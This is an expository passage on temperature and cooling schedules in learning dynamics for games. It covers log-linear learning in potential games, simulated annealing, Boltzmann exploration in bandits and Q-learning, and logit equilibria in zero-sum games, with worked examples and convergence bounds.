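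Ferraioli and Ventre (2012), in *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games*, prove that metastable distributions exist from every starting point in potential games whose shape stays essentially the same as the number of players grows. Play reaches these distributions in polynomial time if β is not too large compared with the inverse of the largest change in potential from a single move. They also construct a potential game that has no such distributions, so some such restriction on the games is necessary.

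### A fixed temperature with a guaranteed running time

Maddux and colleagues were the first to bound the number of rounds that log-linear learning needs in general potential games to bring the expected potential within ε of its maximum. Earlier bounds covered only special classes, such as routing games or games with interchangeable players, and grew exponentially in 1/ε.

On their scale from 0 to 1, with Δ again the gap between the two highest potential values, $A\ge4$ actions for each of $N$ players and $M$ profiles within ε/2 of the maximum, they tighten the earlier condition on the fixed β to

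$$\beta\ge\frac{1}{\max\{\varepsilon/2,\Delta\}}\ln\left[\frac{A^N-M}{M}\left(\frac4\varepsilon-1\right)\right],$$

and prove that the target holds, from any start, after

$$t\ge\frac{25N^2A^5}{16\pi^2}\,e^{4\beta}\left(\ln\ln A^N+\ln\beta+2\ln\frac4\varepsilon\right)$$

rounds. The proof splits the error in two. Half of ε covers the shortfall of the long-run distribution at this β, and the other half covers the distance that remains between play and that distribution. For the second part they use a log-Sobolev constant, a measure of how fast a Markov chain loses information about its start. Their lower bound on it multiplies the long-run probability of the rarest profile by the cube of the least likely choice probability. Each of these four factors can be as small as $e^{-\beta}$, up to constants, and together they produce $e^{4\beta}$.

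The running time is exponential in the number of players, despite the factor of only $N^2$, because there are $A^N$ profiles and β therefore grows in proportion to $N$. Maddux and colleagues point out that no method can be expected to avoid this in general, since finding a near-maximal potential is computationally hard. For a fixed Δ larger than ε, the time is polynomial in 1/ε, with a power that depends on Δ. Their summary gives this power as 1/Δ, but substituting the prescribed β into $e^{4\beta}$ gives 4/Δ.

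Their experiments use two players with ten actions each and identical payoffs. One profile pays 1, another pays 1 − Δ, and the other 98 pay random amounts below 1 − Δ. They set β by the formula and average over ten such games. The table shows β for the cases they ran.

| Δ | ε | Prescribed β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 90 |
| 0.075 | 0.05 | 120 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 83 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 99 |

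Play reached the target accuracy in the simulations, but it took longer for smaller ε, and the time grew more than proportionally as Δ shrank. The table suggests that Δ matters so much because halving it doubles β, while dividing ε by five raises β by only a fifth.

The theorem is useless for predicting the running time in these games. At Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, its bound is about $10^{162}$ rounds. The general bound of Auletta and colleagues, which contains $e^{\beta}$ instead of $e^{4\beta}$ on this scale, gives about $3\times10^{42}$ for the same β and accuracy. Both bounds assume that play may have to cross the full range of the potential, but random payoffs leave many easier paths. The theorem's formula for β is more useful than its bound on the running time. Maddux and colleagues name lower bounds on the running time as future work.

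They also prove a bound under which binary log-linear learning needs at most eight times as many rounds. Since it uses two payoffs per turn instead of $A$, by this bound it uses fewer payoffs in total when there are many actions. Their guarantee for noisy payoffs requires errors below τ/2, but it also adds a term to the shortfall in potential that is proportional to the error and grows exponentially with the number of players. The errors must therefore be far smaller than τ/2 for the guarantee to be useful.

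### Game P with 10,000 rounds

Suppose play starts at (B,B) and we care about its state after 10,000 rounds. Game P's chain has only four states, so we can calculate the answer directly.

| β | τ | Average rounds to escape (B,B) | Long-run chance of not being at (A,A) | Chance after 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 34 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 222 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 2.88 | 0.347 | 1,270 | 0.0032 | 0.0035 |
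| 3 | 0.333 | 1,620 | 0.0025 | 0.0045 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 11,900 | 0.0003 | 0.43 |

For β up to 2, play settles long before the last round, and the only loss comes from chance moves. At β = 4 the long-run distribution is excellent, but the rounds end before one relaxation time has passed. The best fixed value, β = 2.88, allows about eight relaxation times.

Compared with playing at β = 3, playing too hot at β = 2 raises the failure rate fourfold, while playing too cold at β = 4 raises it nearly a hundredfold.

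The next table compares falling temperature schedules on the same chain. The figures for the smooth schedules are calculated as if play jumped directly between (A,A) and (B,B), a simplification that changes them very little at these temperatures.

| Schedule over 10,000 rounds | Chance of not being at (A,A) at the end |
|---|---|
| Best fixed temperature, β = 2.88 | 0.0035 |
| Four equal stages at β = 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.0048 |
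| 1,000 rounds at β = 2, then 3,000 at 2.75, then 6,000 at 3.25 | 0.0019 |
| Geometric, τ from 1 to 0.25 | 0.0036 |
| Geometric, τ from 0.5 to 0.28 | 0.0022 |
| Logarithmic, τ = 3/ln(t + 2) | 0.0025 |
| Logarithmic, τ = 2/ln(t + 2) | 0.12 |
| Logarithmic, τ = 2/ln(2 + t/8) | 0.0016 |

The last schedule is close to the best possible. To derive it, let $b$ be the chance that play is at (B,B) and let $y=e^{-2\beta}$. Each round moves about $yb/4$ of probability from (B,B) to (A,A). A player loses 4 in payoff by leaving (A,A), compared with 2 by leaving (B,B), so only about $y^2/4$ moves back. $b$ therefore falls fastest when $y=b/2$, by about $b^2/16$ per round. Keeping $y=b/2$ as $b$ falls gives $b\approx16/t$ and $e^{2\beta}\approx t/8$.

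The last two rows have the same constant, 2, in front of the logarithm, and both satisfy Hajek's condition. Dividing $t$ by 8 inside the logarithm doesn't change whether the theorem applies, but it cuts the failure rate from 12 percent to 0.16 percent. It lowers β by only about one unit, but this multiplies the escape rate by eight.

### Does cooling beat the best fixed temperature?

Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis doubted in 1992 that theory gave any convincing reason to prefer a falling temperature. All the positive results they knew of on how running time grows with problem size used a constant temperature, chosen to suit that size. One concerns maximum matching, the problem of finding the largest set of links in a network such that no two share an endpoint. If each of $n$ nodes has a bounded number of links, annealing finds such a set in expected time of order $n^5$. This is slower than other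 algorithms, and without the bound on links, annealing does not achieve polynomial expected time under any schedule, fixed or falling.

They also compare the guarantees for someone who only needs to visit an optimum once and can record it. The proven bound on the chance of never having visited one shrinks like a power of $t$ on a logarithmic schedule with a large enough constant, but exponentially at any fixed temperature, even an infinite one, where the search is a random walk. They don't recommend the random walk, because the constants in such bounds are so large that the comparison has little practical meaning.

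Later work makes the rate for logarithmic cooling explicit, though for a different process. Tang and Zhou (2021), in *Simulated Annealing from Continuum to Discretization*, study a point that moves downhill on a smooth function while random noise, scaled by the temperature, pushes it about. With temperature $E/\ln t$ and critical depth $E_*<E$, the chance of being more than δ above the minimum falls at least as fast as, up to an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent,

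$$t^{-\min\{\delta/E,\;(1-E_*/E)/2\}}.$$

The two terms are equal at $E=E_*+2\delta$, so the best guarantee again comes from a constant somewhat above the critical depth. For $E_*=2$ and $\delta=0.5$ the rate is only $t^{-1/6}$, and their upper bound on the constant multiplying this rate grows exponentially with the dimension. They leave open whether the rate is the best possible. In Game P, the same ratio of constant to critical depth gives the faster rate $t^{-2/3}$.

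Neither result compares the best falling schedule with the best fixed temperature over the same number of rounds, but Game P allows that comparison. Over $T$ rounds, the best fixed temperature fails with probability of about $(4/T)(1+\ln(T/4))$, compared with $16/T$ for the best schedule. The fixed temperature is therefore about 2.2 times as likely to fail after 10,000 rounds and 3.4 times as likely after a million. This ratio grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

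Cooling has a larger advantage over a fixed temperature when every round counts, not just the last. At the best fixed temperature for this purpose, β ≈ 1.96, play spends about 400 of the 10,000 rounds away from (A,A). Under the schedule τ = 2/ln(2 + t/8), it spends roughly 100 rounds away, because the early rounds are hot enough for play to reach (A,A) quickly and the later ones are cold enough for it to stay there.

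A stronger argument for cooling is that the right fixed temperature is usually unknown. The four-stage schedule above fails with probability 0.0048, no better than fixed play at β = 3. But raising β by one in every stage, to 2, 3, 4 and 5, only changes the probability to 0.0047, while raising β from 3 to 4 in fixed play increases it to 0.43. A schedule that starts hot enough passes through the useful temperatures wherever they are, and stages that are too hot or too cold waste only their own share of the rounds.

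Stepwise and geometric cooling both do this. With a stepwise schedule, play at each temperature is also an ordinary Markov chain, so mixing-time bounds apply to each stage, and an observer can check whether average payoffs have stopped drifting before the next cut. Geometric cooling spends equal time on each halving of τ, so it suits someone who knows the right temperature only to within a factor of ten. But it needs sensible endpoints. In the table, narrowing the range from 1–0.25 to 0.5–0.28 helped more than switching between smooth schedules of similar range would have.

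Simulated annealing has had mixed results in optimisation practice. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis describe a large set of tests by David Johnson and colleagues with geometric cooling. At splitting a network into two parts with few links between them, annealing beat the best traditional methods by at most about 5 percent for the same computing time. On the travelling salesman problem, it consistently lost to a specialised algorithm. In a separate comparison of three cooling schedules on the network-splitting problem, solution quality differed by up to 10 percent.

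Someone who is computing an equilibrium and can compare results can also restart play from random profiles. In Game P, play at zero temperature from a random starting profile ends at (A,A) with probability 1/2, so ten independent restarts all miss it about once in a thousand times, and each takes only a few rounds. But with ten copies of the game, which annealing can repair one at a time, a single restart gets all ten right with probability 1/1,024, and with 50 copies restarting is impractical. Players who learn from their own payoffs face a more basic problem, because someone must tell them all to restart and must remember the best outcome so far.

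### Rules that stay fast with many players

Standard log-linear learning gives every player equally many turns on average. This slows convergence in a large group of interchangeable players, because most turns go to players whose action is already common. In 2010, Devavrat Shah and Jinwoo Shin proposed giving more turns to players with rarer actions. They showed that convergence time then grows roughly linearly with the number of players in a class of congestion games where everyone has the same choices.

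*Fast Convergence in Semi-Anonymous Potential Games*, by Holly Borowski and Jason Marden, extends the idea to several groups with different actions. Each player revises at random times, at a rate inversely proportional to the number of players in her group who currently use her action, and makes an ordinary logit choice each time. Every action in use within a group therefore has the same total revision rate, however few players use it.

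The modified rule also changes the long-run distribution. Under the standard rule, the probability of a given headcount is proportional to $e^{\beta\Phi}$ times the number of ways to assign players to actions, and this number strongly favours even splits when groups are large. The modified rule removes the number of assignments from the product, so its β need not rise with the number of players. For a fixed number of groups and actions, the guaranteed time grows like $n\ln\ln n$ with $n$ players, but it is exponential in the numbers of groups and actions. The rule also requires each player to know how many others in her group share her action.

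In one test, two groups of seven players choose between resources, while a third group has no choice and contributes nothing. The table shows the β at which long-run welfare is 98 percent of its maximum, and the expected number of revisions needed to get close to that level.

| Rule | β, 1 idle player | Revisions | β, 500 idle players | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard log-linear learning | 3.77 | 9,430 | 3.77 | 323,277 |
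| Shah and Shin | 2.39 | 1,325 | 3.72 | 15,550 |
| Borowski and Marden | 1.28 | 743 | 1.28 | 743 |

This example favours the new rule because it includes idle players, as the paper partly acknowledges. In a second test, which assigns sensors of different strength to targets, the standard rule was faster with few weak sensors but slower with more. The guarantee also still holds when players join and leave, if they do so slowly enough.

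### Choosing a temperature when communication is poor

*Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks* (Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) studies players who each want to match their neighbours but see their neighbours' actions only through noisy links. If each message is wrong with probability $p$ and players average over many messages per turn, the long-run distribution is that of ordinary log-linear learning with β multiplied by $1-2p$. For messages that get lost with probability $p$, the factor is $1-p$.

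Bad links thus raise the effective temperature. With a fifth of messages wrong, a nominal β of 3 has the effect of 1.8, so a schedule must end at a lower nominal temperature to compensate. But the behaviour of a player who acts on a single message per turn matches the formula only at high temperatures. If she has one neighbour, she will choose wrongly at least as often as the message is wrong, however cold the schedule. To choose better, she would need more messages per turn rather than further cooling.

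*Randomization to Balance Performance under Nominal and Compromised Communication* gives a reason to stop cooling early. Players spread out to cover resources, and a player who loses contact acts as if nobody else were there. At zero temperature, all such players may crowd onto the same valuable resource. In an example with 100 players, a temperature of τ = 0.107 lowers performance by 3 percent of the optimum when communication works and raises it by 10 percent from its worst level when communication fails. The paper proves that every game has a temperature that is nearly optimal when communication works and keeps some value when it fails. It also proves that no rule for choosing the temperature can keep that value above a fixed level in all games, because players with enough worthless options spread out over those instead. Both results concern long-run performance, not how fast play reaches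 it.

### Signs of cooling too fast

Once a process has mixed, its distribution no longer depends on where it started. The most direct check is therefore to run the same schedule from several starting profiles and compare where the runs end. In Game P at β = 4, after 10,000 rounds, almost all runs from (A,A) are still there, but only 57 percent of those from (B,B) have reached (A,A). At β = 3, the two groups differ by 0.2 percentage points. If the share of runs that end at each equilibrium follows the mix of starting profiles, as on the ring, cooling was too fast.

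Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement, because ten runs that all begin near (B,B) may all end there. The starting profiles should therefore include some that are far apart and, if possible, every known equilibrium.

Reheating is a useful second check when only one run is available. It means raising the temperature until play moves freely, holding it there, and cooling again. In Game P, 1,000 rounds at τ = 0.5 bring a run stuck at (B,B) to (A,A) about 97 percent of the time, but dislodge a run already at (A,A) less than 2 percent of the time. If reheating changes the outcome, the first cooling was probably too fast, and the second should be slower. Players may not be able to tell from their own payoffs which outcome has the higher potential, since the column player in Game P earns more at (B,B).

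## Cooling when players must learn payoffs by trying actions

In smooth fictitious play and log-linear learning, a player can calculate what each of her actions would earn. A payoff-based learner sees only the payoff of the action she chose, as a driver knows how long her own route took but not how long the others would have. Her estimate for an action can therefore improve only when she plays it. Lowering the temperature improves her choices if her estimates are right, but if they are wrong, she less often tries the actions that would correct them.

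### The exploration limit

Suppose the player has $n$ actions and her estimates never differ by more than $R$. In the logit formula, no term in the denominator exceeds that of the action with the highest estimate. The least favoured action therefore has probability

$$p\ge\frac{e^{-R/\tau}}{n},$$

which is $t^{-R/c}/n$ on the schedule $\tau=c/\ln t$. These probabilities have an infinite sum if $c\ge R$ and a finite one if $c<R$. The ordinary Borel–Cantelli lemma does not cover this case, because her choices depend on earlier payoffs and so are not independent. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, use an extended version that allows for this dependence. It implies that, if $c\ge R$, she tries every action infinitely often with probability one.

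Those trials can be very rare. With $R=c=1$ and two actions, the bound guarantees only about seven trials of the less favoured action, on average, in a million rounds. The table shows how the guarantee changes with $c$ for two actions. The last column gives the most payoff a player can lose per round to randomness at that temperature.

| c | τ after a million rounds | Guaranteed trials by then, on average | Largest loss from randomness |
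|---|---|---|---|
| R/2 | 0.036R | 0.8 | 0.010R |
| R | 0.072R | 7 | 0.020R |
| 2R | 0.145R | 1,000 | 0.040R |
| 10R | 0.724R | 140,000 | 0.20R |

Going from $c=R$ to $c=2R$ doubles the possible loss but multiplies the guaranteed trials by about 140.

The power-law schedules of smooth fictitious play cool too fast when players must try an action to learn its payoff. With $\tau=1/\sqrt t$, an action whose estimate is 0.5 below the best gets fewer than eight further trials on average, no matter how long the run is. If its estimate is still that low after 1,000 rounds, the chance that the player ever tries it again is below 0.00002. Not trying an action again would do no harm in smooth fictitious play, because the player updates the averages of all her actions every round.

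Log-linear learning also needs a logarithmic schedule, but only so that play can escape inferior equilibria. The constant in that schedule must be at least the critical depth, which is 2 in Game P. The exploration limit applies even to a player with no opponents, and its constant depends on the range of her payoffs, which is 10 for the row player in Game P. Play may still stay at (B,B) when the schedule meets this limit, because one player occasionally trying A barely changes what the other has learned.

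Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues require that the learner try every action infinitely often and that her choice approach the action with the highest estimate. They call this "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". For a learner who always faces the same choice, their logit rule sets $\tau_t=C_t/\ln t$, where $C_t$ is the current difference between her highest and lowest estimates, so she does not need to know $R$ in advance. With two actions, this rule picks the one with the lower estimate with probability exactly $1/(1+t)$, whatever the payoffs. They show that a simpler rule also meets both requirements. Under this rule, the learner chooses at random with probability proportional to $1/t$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

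### Why one temperature can fail even for one player

Exploring forever does not ensure a good average payoff. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) studies one player who repeatedly chooses among actions with fixed average rewards. It measures total regret, which is regret multiplied by the number of rounds $T$. With two actions whose average rewards differ by $\Delta$, the lowest achievable total regret is of order $\ln T/\Delta$.

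Even a player who knows both averages must cool roughly as fast as $\Delta/\ln t$ to achieve this order, because otherwise she chooses the worse action too often. But a player who has to learn the averages can cool too fast. In one of their examples, one action always pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 with probability $0.5+\Delta$ and 0 otherwise. If the risky action first pays 0, its estimate is 0.5 below the safe action's. If $\tau$ stays below $0.5/\ln t$ from the start, she may then never try the risky action again.

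In an example with Δ = 0.1 and $\tau=0.25/\ln t$, the player starts by trying each action once. The risky action, which is the better one, pays 0 on that trial with probability 0.4. If it does, she tries it again in round $t$ with probability $1/(1+t^2)$, and the probability that she never does is 0.68. About 27 percent of such players therefore give up the better action after a single trial. Slower cooling, at $\tau=0.5/\ln t$, ensures that she returns to it. But even with correct estimates, she would still choose the worse action in about 6 percent of rounds after a million rounds. The constant must be at least 0.5 to avoid the first problem and at most 0.1 to avoid the second.

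A player who knows both Δ and $T$ can solve this by cooling in two stages. With $K$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues hold τ at 1 for the first $16eK\ln T/\Delta^2$ rounds and then switch to $\Delta/\ln(t\Delta^2)$. For two actions, Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, the first stage takes 120,000 rounds. The paper describes this schedule as non-monotone and concludes that every monotone schedule is suboptimal, which is too strong because the temperature in this schedule never rises.

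Their main remedy gives each action its own temperature. In the random-shock version of logit choice, they replace the shock scale τ with $C/\sqrt{N_i}$, where $N_i$ counts the trials of action $i$, so an action's temperature falls only as the player tries it. Suppose $C=0.5$ and the player has tried the risky action once, earning 0, and the safe one 10,000 times. The noise on the risky action is then 100 times as large as on the safe one, and with shocks centred on zero she tries the risky action again in about one round in five. Each inferior action adds regret of order $\ln^2T/\Delta$, and the player doesn't need to know Δ or $T$. *Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (2019) keeps a common temperature but inserts increasingly long phases of purely random choice. This slows the growth of regret in $T$ to order $\ln^{1+\alpha}T$, for any chosen α > 0.

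The same problem arises when the learner's actions also affect which situation she faces next. For this setting, Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*, prove the first regret bounds for standard Q-learning, in which the estimates include discounted future payoffs. Let $r$ be the range of these estimates and Δ the smallest amount by which an inferior action falls short of the best. With $\tau=c/\ln t$, total regret over $N$ rounds is at most of order

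$$N^{1/2+4r/c}+N^{1-\Delta/(2c)},$$

ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the discounting. The first term comes from errors in the estimates and the second from choosing inferior actions. For the bound to show that average regret vanishes, $c$ must exceed $8r$. Even if Δ is as large as $r$, the best choice of $c$ gives only $N^{17/18}$. If Δ is a tenth of $r$, it gives about $N^{0.994}$, which is almost no guarantee at all.

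Separating exploration from temperature gives a better bound, close to $N^{9/10}$ for any Δ. In round $n$, the learner chooses uniformly at random with probability $n^{-0.1}$, and otherwise makes a logit choice at a temperature that falls slowly as a power law. After a million rounds, she still chooses uniformly at random about a quarter of the time. The standard rule is simpler than methods that add a bonus to the estimates of uncertain actions, but it performs much worse, since those methods achieve order $\sqrt N$.

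### Learning payoffs and strategies at two speeds

In a game, a player's estimates can also go out of date because her opponents are learning. Leslie and Collins (2003), in *Convergent multiple-timescales reinforcement learning algorithms in normal form games*, proposed learning payoffs quickly and changing strategies slowly. At a fixed temperature their method converges to a logit equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and in games where all players receive the same payoff, but it fails in some other simple games. Leslie and Collins (2004), in *Generalised weakened fictitious play*, extended the approach to falling temperatures. Apart from constants that shift the step sizes, each player does the following in round $n$:

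1. Draw an action $a$ from the current strategy $\pi_n$, play it and observe the payoff $u_n$.
2. Update the estimate of that action only. If this is her $k$th trial of it,

$$Q(a)\leftarrow Q(a)+k^{-\rho_\lambda}\bigl[u_n-Q(a)\bigr].$$

3. Set the temperature to $\tau_n=(\max Q-\min Q)/(\rho\ln n)$, and let $L_n$ be the logit choice on the estimates.
4. Move the strategy a small step towards it:

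$$\pi_{n+1}=\pi_n+n^{-\rho_\alpha}(L_n-\pi_n),\qquad \rho_\alpha>\rho_\lambda .$$

Players update both their payoff estimates and their strategies every round, but the strategy steps shrink faster. *Game-theoretical control with continuous action sets* explains that one can then analyse the strategies as if the estimates had already converged to the payoffs under the current strategies.

The temperature must leave enough trials for this to work. Under the rule in step 3, each action keeps a probability of at least order $n^{-\rho}$, so the wait between trials is at most of order $n^{\rho}$ rounds. Opponents' strategies move by about $n^{-\rho_\alpha}$ per round, so an action's payoff can drift by about $n^{\rho-\rho_\alpha}$ between trials. Each trial corrects at least a fraction $n^{-\rho_\lambda}$ of the error. Corrections outpace the drift if

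$$\rho<\rho_\alpha-\rho_\lambda .$$

Leslie and Collins require $\rho_\lambda>1/2$, so that random variation in payoffs averages out, and $\rho_\alpha\le1$. Hence $\rho$ must be below 1/2. If $\tau=c/\ln n$, then $c$ must be more than twice the current range of the payoff estimates, which is double the minimum needed just to ensure that players try every action infinitely often.

Under these conditions, play converges with probability one to the set of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games, potential games and almost all two-player games where one player has only two actions. In the same paper, the temperature can fall to zero at any speed if players know their payoffs and see their opponents' actions, so the logarithmic schedule is needed only because players must learn their payoffs by trying actions.

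Leslie and Collins tested the method with ρ = 0.1 on a two-action game. In its only equilibrium, the first player uses the two actions with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and the second player with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. Over ten million rounds, the strategies spiralled towards this equilibrium. With two actions, step 3 gives the action with the lower estimate a probability of $1/(1+n^{\rho})$, which is still 0.17 at the end of the run. Each action's logit probability then jumps between 0.17 and 0.83 whenever the estimates change order. The strategy moves slowly and averages these probabilities, so it can settle at unequal probabilities even though both actions earn the same.

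### Choosing directly from the estimates

In the individual Q-learning of Leslie and Collins, a player has no separate strategy and makes a logit choice directly on her estimates. When she plays action $a$, she divides the step size by the probability $p(a)$ with which she chose it:

$$Q(a)\leftarrow Q(a)+\frac{\lambda}{p(a)}\bigl[u-Q(a)\bigr].$$

A player tries a low-probability action less often but adjusts her estimate of its payoff more after each trial, so on average all estimates approach their targets at the same rate. At a fixed temperature, play converges with probability one to a logit equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and in two-player games with identical payoffs. If the players learn at different rates, play also converges in some games where many other learning rules fail.

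Cooling makes dividing by $p(a)$ risky, because one trial of a very unlikely action can change its estimate enormously. *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (2021) handles this in games where the payoffs and the next state depend on both players' actions. Each player updates action estimates quickly and state values slowly, without seeing the opponent's actions.

On the $k$th visit to a state, the learning rate is $k^{-\rho_\alpha}$, with $\rho_\alpha$ between 1/2 and 1. If the estimates have range $R$ and $\tau=c/\ln k$, dividing the learning rate by the smallest possible probability of an action gives a step of order $k^{R/c-\rho_\alpha}$. The proof requires the squares of these steps to have a finite sum, so $2(\rho_\alpha-R/c)>1$. Since $\rho_\alpha$ is below 1, $c$ must again exceed $2R$.

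| Guarantee | Constant c, relative to the range of the estimates |
|---|---|
| Every action tried for ever | At least 1 |
| Two-speed learning reaches the Nash set (Leslie and Collins) | More than 2 |
| Decentralised Q-learning in zero-sum Markov games | More than 2 |
| Average regret vanishes for one Q-learner (Singh, Chandak and colleagues) | More than 8 |

These constants are sufficient for the proofs, and smaller ones may work in particular games.

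If the temperature stops at a positive floor, every action's probability stays above a fixed level, and cooling towards the floor can be much faster. In one schedule from the decentralised Q-learning paper, the gap between the temperature and its floor shrinks like $1/k$. The remaining error in the values of states is then at most a multiple of the final temperature, but this multiple is at least 2,900 with two actions per player and a discount factor of 0.9 per round.

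### Staying at a positive temperature

*Entropy-driven dynamics and robust learning procedures in games* (Coucheney, Gaujal and Mertikopoulos, 2013) keeps the temperature fixed and connects it with memory. Players score each action by its past payoffs, multiplying the weight of each payoff by λ for every unit of time that passes, and make a logit choice based on the scores. An action that always pays $u$ eventually scores $u/\tau$, where $\tau=\ln(1/\lambda)$, so players make logit choices at temperature τ. With λ = 0.9 the temperature is 0.105, and with λ = 0.99 it is 0.010. Players with a lower temperature therefore have longer memories and respond more slowly when the game changes.

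In potential games, a version of logit learning in which players use only their own payoffs converges with probability one to logit equilibria near strict Nash equilibria. In a strict Nash equilibrium, any player who deviates alone is worse off. The convergence result holds even if payoff observations are noisy or delayed and players update at different times.

In 2017, Johanne Cohen, Amélie Héliou and Panayotis Mertikopoulos showed how players can reach an exact Nash equilibrium in potential games. Their players use exponential weights and add a separate minimum probability for every action. Play converges to an approximate equilibrium if the minimum is fixed, and to a Nash equilibrium with probability one if the minimum falls to zero at a suitable rate.

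### How the number of rounds depends on temperature

Convergence in the limit does not show how long learning takes. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games* (Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright, 2024) bounds the running time of two-speed learning at a fixed temperature. Players start from uniform strategies and divide each step in an action's payoff estimate by the probability of playing that action. For an expected Nash gap of ε, summed over the two players, the bound uses a temperature τ proportional to ε and a ratio of strategy speed to estimate speed proportional to $\tau^3$. Halving the temperature makes the strategy eight times slower relative to the estimates.

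Faizal and colleagues avoid a running time exponential in 1/ε by following the strategy itself. The exploration limit suggests exponential growth because the logit probability of an inferior action can be as small as $e^{-R/\tau}/n$, and an earlier bound by Zaiwei Chen and colleagues did grow that fast. But with step size $s$, the strategy loses at most a fraction $s$ of each action's probability per round, so after $k$ rounds every action still has probability at least $(1-s)^k/n$. For example, with two actions, payoffs between −1 and 1, τ = 0.02 and $s=0.001$, the logit choice may give an action a probability of only about $4\times10^{-44}$, but after 5,000 rounds the strategy still gives it a probability of at least 1/300.

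The resulting bound is of order

$$\frac{n^{10}}{\varepsilon^{8+\nu}}\ln\frac1\varepsilon$$

rounds, where ν can be any positive number but a smaller one increases the constants. Ignoring ν and the logarithm, halving ε multiplies the bound by 256, compared with 4 when players know their payoffs and see each other's strategies. For two actions and ε = 0.01, the powers alone come to about $10^{19}$ rounds. The result shows that the time is polynomial, but nobody should use it to plan a run.

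### How failure shows

When cooling has gone too far, the player stops trying some action, so her estimate of its payoff stops changing. Her strategy may then look settled even though play is far from any equilibrium.

This can happen in Game Z. Suppose the row player has tried action 1 only when the column player chose action 2, so she estimates its payoff at −1. She has also earned 1 from action 2 in each of ten rounds. The column player then switches to action 1, after which the row player's action 2 pays −1 every round. After 990 more rounds, her average payoff from action 2 is −0.98, still slightly above her estimate for action 1. At τ = 0.001 she would try action 1 only about once in 500 million rounds, although it would now pay 2. The column player earns 1 per round and has no reason to switch, so play appears stable even though the Nash gap is 3. At τ = 0.03, the row player would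 try action 1 in about a third of rounds and soon learn that it now pays more than action 2.

To spot this problem, a player can record how often and how recently she tried each action. If she has stopped trying one, cooling may have been too fast, or she may have rightly abandoned a bad action. To find out which, she can play the action for a few rounds and compare the payoffs with her old estimate. In Game Z, a single trial would yield 2 instead of the expected −1. She needs more trials if payoffs are noisy, but a short block is best because her opponents may respond to a long one and change the payoff she is trying to measure.

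## Cooling towards mixed equilibria in zero-sum games

In Game Z, every move by one player gives the other a reason to move. The same happens when the players shift their probabilities gradually, so without damping they circle the mixed equilibrium.

Let $a$ and $b$ be the log-odds of the row and column players' first actions, so $a=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $b=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. Under exponential weights with a constant learning rate η, they change each round according to

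$$a'=a+\eta(5q-2),\qquad b'=b+\eta(2-5p).$$

If η is tiny, play follows a closed loop around the equilibrium. With a larger η, each step follows the tangent of the loop and lands slightly outside it. Near the equilibrium, the distance from it grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+1.44\eta^2}$ per round. At η = 0.1, one loop takes about 53 rounds and increases this distance by almost half. Average play over a loop stays close to the equilibrium, as in the earlier rock-paper-scissors run.

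*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) extends the known result on this circling to games played over several moves with hidden information, such as poker. In these games, play under a broad family of unsmoothed learning rules is Poincaré recurrent, meaning that it keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it has been. The paper also shows that a suitable change to the payoffs makes play converge, though to a slightly different equilibrium.

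### What the entropy bonus adds

An entropy bonus of weight τ pulls each player's log-odds towards zero. The simplest rule with this bonus is a damped logit update,

$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\propto\pi_t(a)^{1-s}\exp\bigl(s\,u_t(a)/\tau\bigr),$$

where $u_t(a)$ is the action's expected payoff against the opponent's current strategy. With $s=1$ the player makes a fresh logit choice every round. With a smaller $s$ her log-odds move only that fraction of the way towards it. The learning rate is $\eta=s/\tau$, and the rule rests only at a logit equilibrium.

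A zero-sum game has exactly one logit equilibrium at each temperature, whereas Game P has three at τ = 1. Ma (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*, gives a short proof that also covers some games with more players. Suppose $(x,y)$ and $(x',y')$ are both logit equilibria of a game with payoff matrix $A$. By the logit formula, $\tau(\ln x-\ln x')$ equals $A(y-y')$ plus a constant. Multiply by $x-x'$, do the same for the column player, and add. The payoff terms cancel because one player's gain is the other's loss, which leaves

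$$\tau\bigl[D(x\|x')+D(x'\|x)+D(y\|y')+D(y'\|y)\bigr]=0.$$

Here $D(x\|x')=\sum_a x(a)\ln\frac{x(a)}{x'(a)}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if the two strategies are the same. The two equilibria must therefore coincide.

The same cancellation explains why play is drawn towards the logit equilibrium. In continuous time, the payoff terms move play around the equilibrium without changing play's divergence from it, and the entropy term shrinks that divergence at a rate of at least τ. Lowering the temperature weakens the pull towards the equilibrium but does not slow the circling around it.

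### The step size in Game Z

Near the logit equilibrium, small deviations $\delta a$ and $\delta b$ under the damped update follow

$$\delta a'=(1-s)\,\delta a+\frac{1.2\,s}{\tau}\,\delta b,\qquad \delta b'=(1-s)\,\delta b-\frac{1.2\,s}{\tau}\,\delta a .$$

The number 1.2 is the product of 5, the slope of each payoff difference in the opponent's probability, and 0.4 × 0.6, the slope of that probability in her log-odds. Each round multiplies the squared distance by

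$$(1-s)^2+\frac{1.44\,s^2}{\tau^2},$$

which is below 1 only if

$$s<\frac{2}{1+1.44/\tau^2}.$$

The limit on the step size $s$ is about 0.014 at τ = 0.1 and 0.00014 at τ = 0.01, so lowering the temperature tenfold requires steps about a hundred times smaller. The inward pull is proportional to $s$ but the overshoot is proportional to $s^2/\tau^2$, so at low temperatures only a very small step keeps the overshoot below the pull.

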